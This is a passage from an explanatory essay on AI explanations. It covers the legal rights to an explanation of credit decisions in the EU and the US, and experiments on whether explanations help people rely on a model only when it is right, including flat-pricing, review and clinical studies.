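| What the reader wants to do | What the explanation has to supply | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next case | Which inputs count, how much, and how they act together | Show the reader new applications and ask what the model will decide. Compare the answers with those of people who had no explanation. |
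| Change the outcome | A change the person can make, its side effects, and how long the offer will hold | Ask the reader to choose between plans, such as waiting two years or taking a better-paid job, and run the chosen plan through the model. |
| Contest an error | The facts the bank used, which of them counted against the applicant, and the policy that is supposed to justify this | Put a missed payment that never happened into the file. See whether the reader finds it and can say why it matters. |
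| Decide whether to rely on the model's advice | How reliable the model is in cases like this one, and signs that this case is unusual | Mix correct and incorrect advice, and count how often the reader accepts each. |
| Judge whether anyone should use the system | What it is for, what data it uses, how well it works and for whom, and who answers for its mistakes | Describe a sound system and a flawed one. See whether the reader can tell which is which and why. |

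An explanation that is adequate for one purpose can easily be inadequate for another. "You would have got the loan if you had been in your job for three years" tells an applicant how to change the outcome, but it would hardly help him predict whether the bank will lend to his neighbour. The full formula would serve both purposes but wouldn't help him contest the bank's policy.

Sometimes the user doesn't need an explanation of the individual decision. Nyrup and Robinson describe how Sendak and colleagues introduced a program that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians wanted to know what data the program used, how its developers had checked it and which decisions it was designed to support. They weren't interested in what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same whatever the cause.

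Tests like these can also catch a plausible but false explanation if the cases are well chosen. Someone who has heard that the image model recognises horses by their legs and manes would correctly predict its answer for a horse picture with the watermark, but could be wrong about a horse picture without it or a car picture with it. Testers therefore need to include cases where the explanation and its likely rivals lead to different predictions, but such cases are hard to choose if nobody yet suspects a watermark.

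### What the public asks for

In February 2019, researchers held two citizens' juries in England, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, on whether AI systems should provide explanations even if this makes them less accurate (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*). Each jury had 18 members of the public, chosen to resemble the population of England. They spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and making a criminal justice decision that depended partly on the risk of reoffending.

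For each use, jurors chose among three systems. The first was less accurate than a human expert but explained its decisions fully. The second was as accurate as an expert and explained its decisions partially, showing which factors mattered but not how. The third was more accurate than an expert but explained nothing.

| System the jurors chose | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
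|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, least accurate | 0% | 3% | 19% | 42% |
| Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | 14% | 6% | 56% | 36% |
| No explanation, most accurate | 86% | 92% | 25% | 22% |

For strokes, 28 per cent of jurors said it was "very" or "fairly" important for the individual to receive an explanation, and 36 per cent said so for kidneys, compared with 67 per cent for recruitment and 72 per cent for criminal justice.

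In health care, jurors mostly argued that accuracy saves lives and avoids wasting kidneys. In recruitment, they thought accuracy mattered less because there may be no single best person for a job, and they wanted rejected candidates to learn how to improve. They also worried more about biased data in the cases outside health care than in those within it. In the criminal justice case, jurors doubted that AI was suited to such a complicated task without human involvement, and one doubted that it could discern something as abstract as the potential to reoffend. Some jurors may therefore have voted for an explanation as much because they opposed automation as because they wanted one.

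Thirty-six people are too few for precise percentages, and the two juries disagreed about recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the partial explanation, while Manchester split evenly between the three systems. The researchers also set the accuracy levels to give jurors clear choices, which real systems might not force. The witnesses in the health cases included people whom the decisions would affect, such as a patient waiting for a kidney, but in the other cases they were people who would use the systems, such as recruitment agency staff. Hearing from a rejected job applicant might have moved the jurors even further.

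A larger set of survey experiments found a similar preference for accuracy. In seven studies with a total of 2,475 participants, published in 2022, Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues found that people liked AI decisions to be interpretable, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when people had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they put accuracy first under those same conditions. This fits the jurors' votes on kidneys well but their votes on criminal justice poorly, since the stakes there are also high. The jurors' doubts about whether AI suits criminal justice may account for some of the difference.

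Doctors may want explanations more than patients do, since they may have to answer for a decision and explain it to the patient. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88 per cent preferred explainable AI, but they weren't asked to trade any accuracy for it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications by specialists and found no consensus on whether clinical AI has to be explainable, and no trend over time.

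Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that policymakers should set different rules for different fields rather than give everyone the same right to an explanation. But the field may matter less than what the person needs to do next. In the kidney case, one group of jurors compared a matched patient to a lottery winner who doesn't care in which order the balls came up. A patient the system keeps passing over is in much the same position as the rejected job applicant, and may well want to know why.

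## What does the law require people to be told?

Legislators and courts have had to decide how much explanation is enough, mostly for credit decisions. In the European Union, people have a right to learn how an automated decision about them was made. In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before machine learning was common in lending.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

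A woman in Austria, whom the court papers call CK, wanted a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator turned her down because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had assessed her automatically and found her credit standing insufficient.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may use them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 also entitles people subject to these decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in a recital (an introductory passage that helps interpret a law),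 so it was unclear whether people had a right to one.

Dun & Bradstreet produced only a score, and the phone operator made the decision. But in 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled in a case about the German company SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* explains that this applies when another company "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to give someone a contract.

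Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and said that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, although the real assessment had led the operator to refuse her a €10 contract. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not told her enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had met its obligation, even though the company had told CK nothing more.

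CK went to court again, and the judges asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Austrian judges then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

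### What the court decided

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled that people have a right to an explanation. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. A plausible account of how credit scores generally work would not be enough, because the explanation must be faithful to what was done in that person's case. The organisation also cannot use the complexity of the process as an excuse for not explaining it.

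The court also required the explanation to be concise and intelligible, and held that neither a complex mathematical formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. It took the main purpose of the right to be helping CK understand the reasons for a decision so that she can contest it. It therefore did not adopt the expert's list as the minimum. The ruling doesn't prevent our applicant's bank from giving him its short formula, but a bank that uses a large neural network can't meet its duty by sending a file of parameters.

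The court suggested that a bank could make a credit profile intelligible by telling the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the judgment contains no rule for choosing which change to mention. If a bank told our applicant only that he needed an income of £44,000, he could argue that the bank had not described the principles it actually applied, because it left out his missed payments. He would have a reasonable case, but the court said only that national judges "could" accept such information.

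The English text of the judgment is also a little vague about how much detail people should get. It requires them to be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they should understand how the organisation used them, but the release isn't binding. The rest of the judgment fits this fuller version better, since a list of data would not describe a procedure. The court also held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the actual result, and that explaining why this differed from the score it sent CK would count as meaningful information.

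Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if this would reveal such a secret, but the court ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret, or someone else's personal data, must give the information to a court or the data-protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. CK might never see the formula, but a judge could appoint someone to check that the explanation matches it.

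The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to national judges, so in February 2025 the case went back to Vienna, more than five years after CK won her ruling. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long, though one case can't show how companies usually respond to requests. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, but the proposals were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

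### When a person decides with a machine's help

The GDPR right may not apply if a loan officer looks at the model's score, reads the file and makes her own decision, because the decision was not fully automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many such cases. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone can ask for an explanation if an organisation made a decision about them based on output from certain "high-risk" AI systems. The Act lists these systems in Annex III, including those for assessing credit, sorting job applicants and supporting law enforcement. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

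The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation, so the applicant would ask the bank, not the software company. The bank must give him "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A recital reproduced by Springlex adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the article, takes this to mean that people must be able to challenge a decision effectively (*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making*, 2026).

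Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR will still govern most fully automated refusals. An essay from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems. That may underrate Article 86, because many organisations involve a person in these decisions, and their customers would otherwise have little to rely on.

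It isn't clear whether people can use this right yet. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a guide from the Austrian social ministry, gave that date for Article 86. The EU then amended the Act with a regulation usually called the AI Omnibus. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July and delayed the duties for many high-risk systems, including those used for credit and employment.

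*Article 113*, which sets the Act's dates, now delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX, and the Commission's copy of the amended Act marks no change to it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that provisions without a date of their own still apply from 2 August 2026. On a plain reading, then, the right to an explanation already applies.

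However, Article 6, the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, is in the postponed part. A bank could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so it has nothing to explain under Article 86 before then. A refused customer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators could have included the right among the other delays if they had wanted to postpone it. The customer's reading seems somewhat stronger, but the amended text doesn't settle the question, so a court may have to decide.

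Even on the customer's reading, a bank may have to explain a model it bought before the supplier has to help. The postponed sections include the supplier's duty to give business customers the information they need to interpret the system's output.

### Principal reasons in American credit law

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Since 1976 it has also required lenders to give people specific reasons when refusing them credit, closing their account or worsening its terms. Congress thought that lenders who had to explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate. It also wanted people to be able to improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake.

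Regulation B, which puts the Act into effect, requires lenders to give the "principal reason(s)" for a decision. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the required score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, explains the requirement in an official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender really considered, and a lender that uses a scoring system must include every principal reason. The CFPB sets no fixed number but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

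The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's stay was too short. It must disclose a reason such as "age of automobile" even if its connection to repaying a loan is unclear. The law therefore requires a partial explanation of what caused the decision, but no justification for using the factor.

A lender with a scoring system also has some freedom in picking the principal reasons. Under one method in the interpretation, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and reports the factors on which he fell furthest below that average. Under another, it uses the average for all applicants. Suppose an American lender used the formula that refused our applicant, and the averages were as follows.

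| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 26 | 40 |
| Missed payments | −16 | −8 | −8 |
| Years in the job | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Compared with people near the pass mark, he is 8 points behind on missed payments and 2 behind on years in the job, but 4 ahead on income, so his notice would not mention income. Compared with all applicants, he is furthest behind on income, by 10 points, so the notice would list income first. The lender may use either method. SHAP requires the same choice of reference. Neither comparison includes the 10-point penalty, because it comes from two factors together.

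These methods suit a scorecard that assigns separate points to each factor. A neural network has no such points, so a lender has to estimate each factor's influence with a method like SHAP. In a circular printed in the Federal Register (2022), the CFPB warned that such explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. It acknowledged that this might not be possible for models that are hard to interpret. A lender that could not give specific and accurate reasons was not allowed to use the model, and could not use its failure to understand its own system as a defence.

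Another circular, first released in September 2023, dealt with reasons that are too vague (CFPB, 2024). Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons, and the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest one. If a model refused someone credit because of his profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop. The law firm Covington objected that the circular contradicted existing law and that the agency had not consulted the public (*CFPB Circular on AI Credit Denials at Odds With Existing Law* (2023)).

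The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, as the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. The circulars were statements of policy that imposed no legal duties of their own, and the Act, the regulation and the official interpretation remain. None of these exempts complex models, so a lender can still break the law by giving inaccurate reasons. But it can no longer look to current CFPB guidance on how the duty applies to a model that nobody can interpret. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) points out that state regulators, courts and people who sue lenders may have adopted positions from the withdrawn guidance.

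The CFPB's amendment to Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, may reduce what people can do with the reasons they get. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes. The duty to give reasons isn't among them, but one removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because of its effect on a protected group. If a notice tells a man that his postcode counted against him, and he can show that this factor mostly excludes people of his ethnicity, he can no longer rely on that effect alone under Regulation B. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, says the rule guts the agency's enforcement of fair lending (NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*).

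Another American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies to lenders, employers, landlords and insurers who turn someone down because of a consumer report. If they used a credit score, they must disclose it and generally up to four key factors that lowered it. A lender must still give its reasons for refusing a loan, because they may differ from the factors that lowered the score.

### Would a loan officer's reasons be enough?

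The table gives a short answer that might satisfy each rule if it applied to our applicant.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | What the person must learn | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Those a machine makes alone, with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | "A program scored your income, missed payments and time in your job. With three years in the job, you would have got the loan." |
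| AI Act, Article 86 | Those an organisation bases on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | "A program scored you below our cutoff, and our loan officer agreed with it. Your missed payments and your new job counted most." |
| Regulation B | Refusals of credit and other adverse credit decisions, by people or machines | The principal reasons | "Number of missed payments. Length of employment." |

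Regulation B comes closest to the single standard for people and machines that critics of the double standard want. When a loan officer decides by her own judgement, the reasons she gives must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that she actually reviewed. She can usually meet this requirement, since she knows what she read. But she may review an applicant's debts and still refuse him because of his accent, without realising it. A notice citing his debts would then look proper and be very hard to prove wrong.

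A loan officer would find the GDPR's standard harder to meet if it applied to her. She could describe the bank's official procedure, but the experiments with stockings and swapped photographs suggest that people often can't report the principles they actually applied. EU law doesn't require her to report them, but it gives people the right to an explanation of automated decisions because of their particular risks, so it does hold machines to a higher standard.

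When a bank official makes a decision with a score in front of her, Article 86 requires an explanation of both the main elements of the decision and the part the score played. Most officials could name the main elements about as well as they explain anything else. But an official may sincerely and wrongly believe that she barely looked at the score. The bank could get better evidence of the score's influence from its records, by checking how often its officials depart from it.

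None of these rules requires anyone to test whether the reader understands the explanation. The GDPR calls for clear and plain language, and for pictures where they would help. Official guidelines that the Court of Justice cites also recommend "real, tangible examples". Judges can decide that an explanation isn't intelligible, but they would normally do so by reading it, and they are used to difficult documents. The CFPB's advice about four reasons is also a guess about readers, and the interpretation cites no evidence for it.

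A notice that read only "Length of employment" would correctly give one of the lender's principal reasons. But a test would soon show that nobody could tell from it whether our applicant should wait two years or take a new job at £44,000.

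## Do explanations help people rely on a model only when it is right?

A loan officer who receives a model's recommendation must decide whether to follow it. An explanation could help her if it tended to look convincing when the model was right and unconvincing when it was wrong. To test whether explanations help in this way, researchers mix right and wrong advice and count how often people accept each.

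Suppose the loan officer reads 100 old applications and predicts whether each borrower repaid. For each one, she also sees the prediction of the bank's model, which is right 80 times. She then does the same with 100 similar applications. The model is again right 80 times, but now each of its predictions comes with an explanation.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice she accepts (out of 80) | 64 | 76 |
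| Wrong advice she accepts (out of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| Her correct predictions (out of 100) | 74 | 80 |

There are only two possible answers, so she is right whenever she rejects wrong advice. Her score is therefore 64 + 10 = 74 without explanations and 76 + 4 = 80 with them. The explanations raised her accuracy but made her worse at telling right advice from wrong, so accuracy alone is a misleading measure of whether they worked. Without them, she accepted 80 per cent of the right advice and 50 per cent of the wrong advice, a gap of 30 percentage points. With them, she accepted 95 and 80 per cent, a gap of 15. She would also have scored 80 by accepting all the advice, so she and the model together do no better than the model alone.

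Her accuracy can rise like this because the model gives much more right advice than wrong advice. If it is right in a proportion *p* of cases, and she accepts a proportion *a* of its right advice and *b* of its wrong advice, then

score = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*).

With *p* = 0.8, each extra point of *a* raises her score four times as much as each extra point of *b* lowers it. Anything that made her accept all advice a little more readily would raise her score, even if it didn't help her tell which advice was wrong.

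The gap between the acceptance rates has a weakness too, because it has to shrink as someone gets close to accepting everything. Psychologists deal with this by separating a person's ability to tell two things apart from her general readiness to answer "yes". Their measure is

*d*′ = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*b*),

where *z* turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For the loan officer, *d*′ goes from 0.84 to 0.80. By this measure, the explanations left her ability to spot wrong advice almost where it was and mainly made her more willing to say yes.

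She may also agree with the model because she had already reached the same answer. Many experimenters therefore ask for an answer before they show the advice. They count over-reliance when someone drops a right answer for wrong advice, and under-reliance when someone keeps a wrong answer despite right advice. If the answer is a number, such as a price, they can calculate the weight of advice,

|*u*₂ − *u*₁| ÷ |*m* − *u*₁|,

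where *u*₁ is the person's first estimate, *u*₂ the final one and *m* the model's. Someone who goes from £300,000 to £350,000 after seeing a model's estimate of £400,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

### Flats with too many bathrooms

If explanations help people catch mistakes, a model that people can read should help even more. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four online experiments with 3,800 laypeople, who estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about the flat. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the estimates. Within each experiment, everyone judged the same flats, and the model's estimates for ordinary flats were the same in every group.

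Seeing all eight weights of the eight-fact model made its estimates harder to predict. People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at predicting its estimates, so they had learned something about how it worked. But on ordinary flats they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact model without its weights. On average, participants would have done better to copy the model than to adjust its estimates.

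The researchers also invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's estimate was far too high. People who could see the $350,000 weight had enough information to work out why, but they corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't see the weights. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices divided by ten, so unfamiliarity with New York prices doesn't explain it.

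In the third experiment, participants priced every flat themselves before they saw the model, and the difference went away. In the fourth, the difference returned, except among people who got a message pointing out the odd combination of rooms. The most likely explanation is that people who were busy reading the model's weights didn't look closely at the flat. Some participants in the third experiment saw the model's estimates labelled "Human Expert", and they followed these about as closely as others followed the model.

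### Explanations that persuade

By 2020 many studies had reported that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the AI was much better at the task than the people. In one, people judging whether reviews were fake got 51.1 per cent right on their own and 74.6 per cent with an AI and its explanations, but the AI alone got 87.0 per cent. As with the loan officer, people could improve a lot simply by agreeing with the AI more often.

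Bansal's team therefore chose cases on which the AI and an average person were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 laypeople online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either the words that LIME picked out in the review or a short argument for the AI's answer to the logic question.

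On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw highlighted words. Explanations did not significantly improve on the answer and confidence alone in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's chosen answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

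It's easy to see how this happened with the logic questions. No program could produce good enough arguments, so one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones. When the AI made a mistake, the reader saw a competent argument for the wrong answer.

When the AI was wrong about the book reviews, however, people who saw its reasons did about 5 per cent better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on this task for themselves, and so learned to rely on it less. They made this guess after seeing the results, but later evidence fits it.

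### Explanations with nothing in them

In a well-known experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to jump the queue at a library photocopier. With no reason given, 60 per cent of people agreed. With the reason "because I'm in a rush", 94 per cent did. But "because I have to make copies", which is hardly a reason at all, got 93 per cent. (These figures are for a small request of five pages.)

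Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, ran a similar test with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw real ones, which mentioned calories and how certain the app was. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. People who read the empty explanations also tended to report more trust in the app than those who read none.

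Groups of ten are far too small to show that empty and real explanations work equally well. The participants all had a background in IT, so they weren't typical lay users. The empty text also promised that the mother would get the best result by following the recommendation, so it wasn't completely empty. Because there was no correct lunch, the experiment couldn't measure whether people were right to comply. The result is still a useful warning that when a study compares explanations with nothing at all, some of the effect may come from having any text on the screen.

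The same caution applies to studies that only ask people how much they trust a system. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) found that average trust in a loan-approval game rose from 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation to 4.22 with an explanation that people could question. The study had 15 participants across four conditions. Participants were also more accepting of a deliberately spoiled model if they could follow or challenge its reasoning.

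### Pooling the experiments

Meta-analyses combine many experiments by putting their results on one scale. A common scale is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. People with an AI did clearly better than people without one (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Having the AI give an explanation made no significant difference. The researchers found this surprising, given how many people were working on explanations, and suggested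 that the field put less effort into them.

I² measures how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Here it was 97.7 per cent, so the averages hide a good deal of real variation. The comparison also sets experiments with explanations against others that differ in many further ways, and it treats heat maps and written arguments alike. It can't rule out that some explanations help and others harm. An earlier meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues in 2022 compared explanations with predictions alone more directly, and also found that explanations often add nothing.

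The same three researchers have since set up a system in which AI agents find new studies, read them and update the results. Its October 2026 run covers only generative AI, which writes text or makes images, and almost none of its studies were in the earlier analysis. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report in *AutoAnalysis* that people gained more from an AI that gave explanations than from one that didn't (*p* = 0.002).

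| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis (generative AI only) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 370 results from 74 papers | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | *g* = 0.64 | *g* = 0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two | *g* = −0.23 | *g* = −0.35 (171 results) |
| Experiments with explanations | No significant difference | Larger gains over the person alone |

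This overturns part of the earlier result, but not the part that matters most here. The new finding is about gains over a person working alone, and a person can make such a gain without getting better at spotting wrong advice, as the loan officer did. Vaccaro and colleagues also describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. Systems that give explanations may differ from the rest in other ways, and they checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

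Generative AI may also look different because its explanations can teach people about the subject. If a student asks a chatbot to solve a physics problem, its explanation is mostly about physics. She may learn enough from it to solve the problem herself, whether or not it describes how the model got its answer. A chart of how much each input counted towards a credit score doesn't show whether the borrower will repay.

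### Fluent and long explanations

A language model can produce a well-written explanation for almost any answer, right or wrong. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with the models' explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People generally overestimated the likelihood, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

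Sunnie Kim and colleagues, also in 2025, compared answers with and without explanations in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on the language model when it was right, and also when it was wrong. But people relied less on wrong answers if the explanation contradicted itself, so at least some of them were reading what it said. (Links to sources helped as well.)

Studies from 2026 mostly found similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's predictions accepted accurate ones more often than inaccurate ones, so they had some sense of when to trust it. When a language model added explanations, people accepted more predictions overall. Acceptance rose at least as much for inaccurate predictions as for accurate ones, and people's decisions did not improve.

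Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people first answered difficult questions alone and got 37.0 per cent right. When they saw the AI's answers, they got 49.8 per cent right. After they read its explanations, they got 48.8 per cent right but were more confident. The researchers had told them that the AI's usual accuracy was about 76 per cent. If it kept to that record, they would have done far better by accepting every answer.

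In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the advice came as a single recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it was broken down by the kind of data behind it. But people overrode 40.0 per cent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the improvement came from accepting more right advice, and people still accepted most of the wrong advice with or without explanations. This is better than the loan officer's result, because her explanations also made her accept more wrong advice.

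### Why wrong advice gets through

One proposed reason is that people treat explanations as "a general signal of competence" instead of evaluating each one, as Zana Buçinca and colleagues put it in a study quoted by Afroogh and colleagues. When the AI in that study was wrong, people did best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

This account is incomplete, because people do respond to what explanations look like. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) gave people an image classifier whose explanations either made sense or didn't. Those who saw the senseless ones significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they had watched it work. People seem to judge an explanation by whether it resembles one a sensible person would give. That would have helped them with the horse pictures and the watermark,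 but it would mislead them about a model that is usually right for reasons that look strange to us, or about a language model that has learned to sound sensible all the time.

People may also skip checking the AI's answer because reading an explanation properly takes effort. Someone who expects the AI to be right most of the time may reasonably decide that the effort isn't worthwhile. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the way out of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. How often people accepted its wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money they could earn by being right. Explanations reduced over-reliance in some of these conditions.

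Explanations work unusually well for mazes because they are easy to check. If the AI claims that a certain exit is the right one and draws the route, anyone can see whether the line goes through a wall, which is much easier than solving the maze. "Missed payments lowered the score by 21 points" doesn't give the loan officer a similar check, even if it is perfectly faithful to the model. She learns what produced the prediction but still can't see whether it is true. Knowing what caused a prediction helps people check it only if wrong predictions tend to have visibly bad causes.

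Even when an explanation shows that a model made its decision for a bad reason, only someone who knows enough to recognise the reason as bad will notice. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
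| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one have no basis for judging the AI's advice. The pooled results show the same pattern. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

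If this is right, lay users are least able to judge an explanation when they most need help, on tasks they can't do well themselves. But the comparison wasn't specifically about explanations, and an explanation could avoid this problem by supplying the missing knowledge or by making the answer easy to check, as in the maze.

### People who know the task

Professionals should be better able to judge when a model is right than the laypeople who priced flats and read beer reviews. A dermatologist, for example, can recognise a rash even if she knows nothing about machine learning. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) watched 23 experienced trivia players compete in teams with AI partners. On the bonus questions, each team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then chose a final answer.

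The teams' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time and their final answers 81.7 per cent. Someone who always knew which of the two AI answers to choose would have been right only 77.6 per cent of the time. The players gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7 per cent of the cases where that could have happened, and they failed to adopt a right answer in 3.9 per cent.

Explanations seem to have played a modest part in this. An observer who knew the game noted what players relied on when they revised an answer. In 54.8 per cent of these decisions, players relied on whether the AI systems agreed, in 35.0 per cent on their own knowledge, and in only 4.4 per cent on an explanation. However, explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with players dropping wrong answers 12 per cent more often.

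Even these players relied partly on the wrong features. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation and checked which predicted that the answer was right and which predicted that players would choose it. Right answers tended to come with explanations that were logically coherent and showed an understanding of the question. Players relied more on quotations and on wording that resembled the question. Citing evidence was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both. Every team saw explanations, so the tournament can't show how the players would have done without them. Trivia players also usually recognise a right answer when they see one, which is less true of doctors reading an unclear scan.

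The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. Afroogh and colleagues describe a study in neuroradiology in which detailed, fluent reasons written by GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. They also cite an experiment with 457 clinicians diagnosing patients with acute respiratory failure. A deliberately biased AI lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, even though it came with explanations that might have helped them notice the bias.

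In the original experiment, published by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, the biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 points when it gave no explanations, slightly more than when it gave them. So the explanations didn't cause the harm and may have reduced it a little, though the difference could be due to chance. Knowing the task wasn't enough for the clinicians to see from the highlighted pictures that something was wrong with the model.

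### Is it a mistake to expect calibration?

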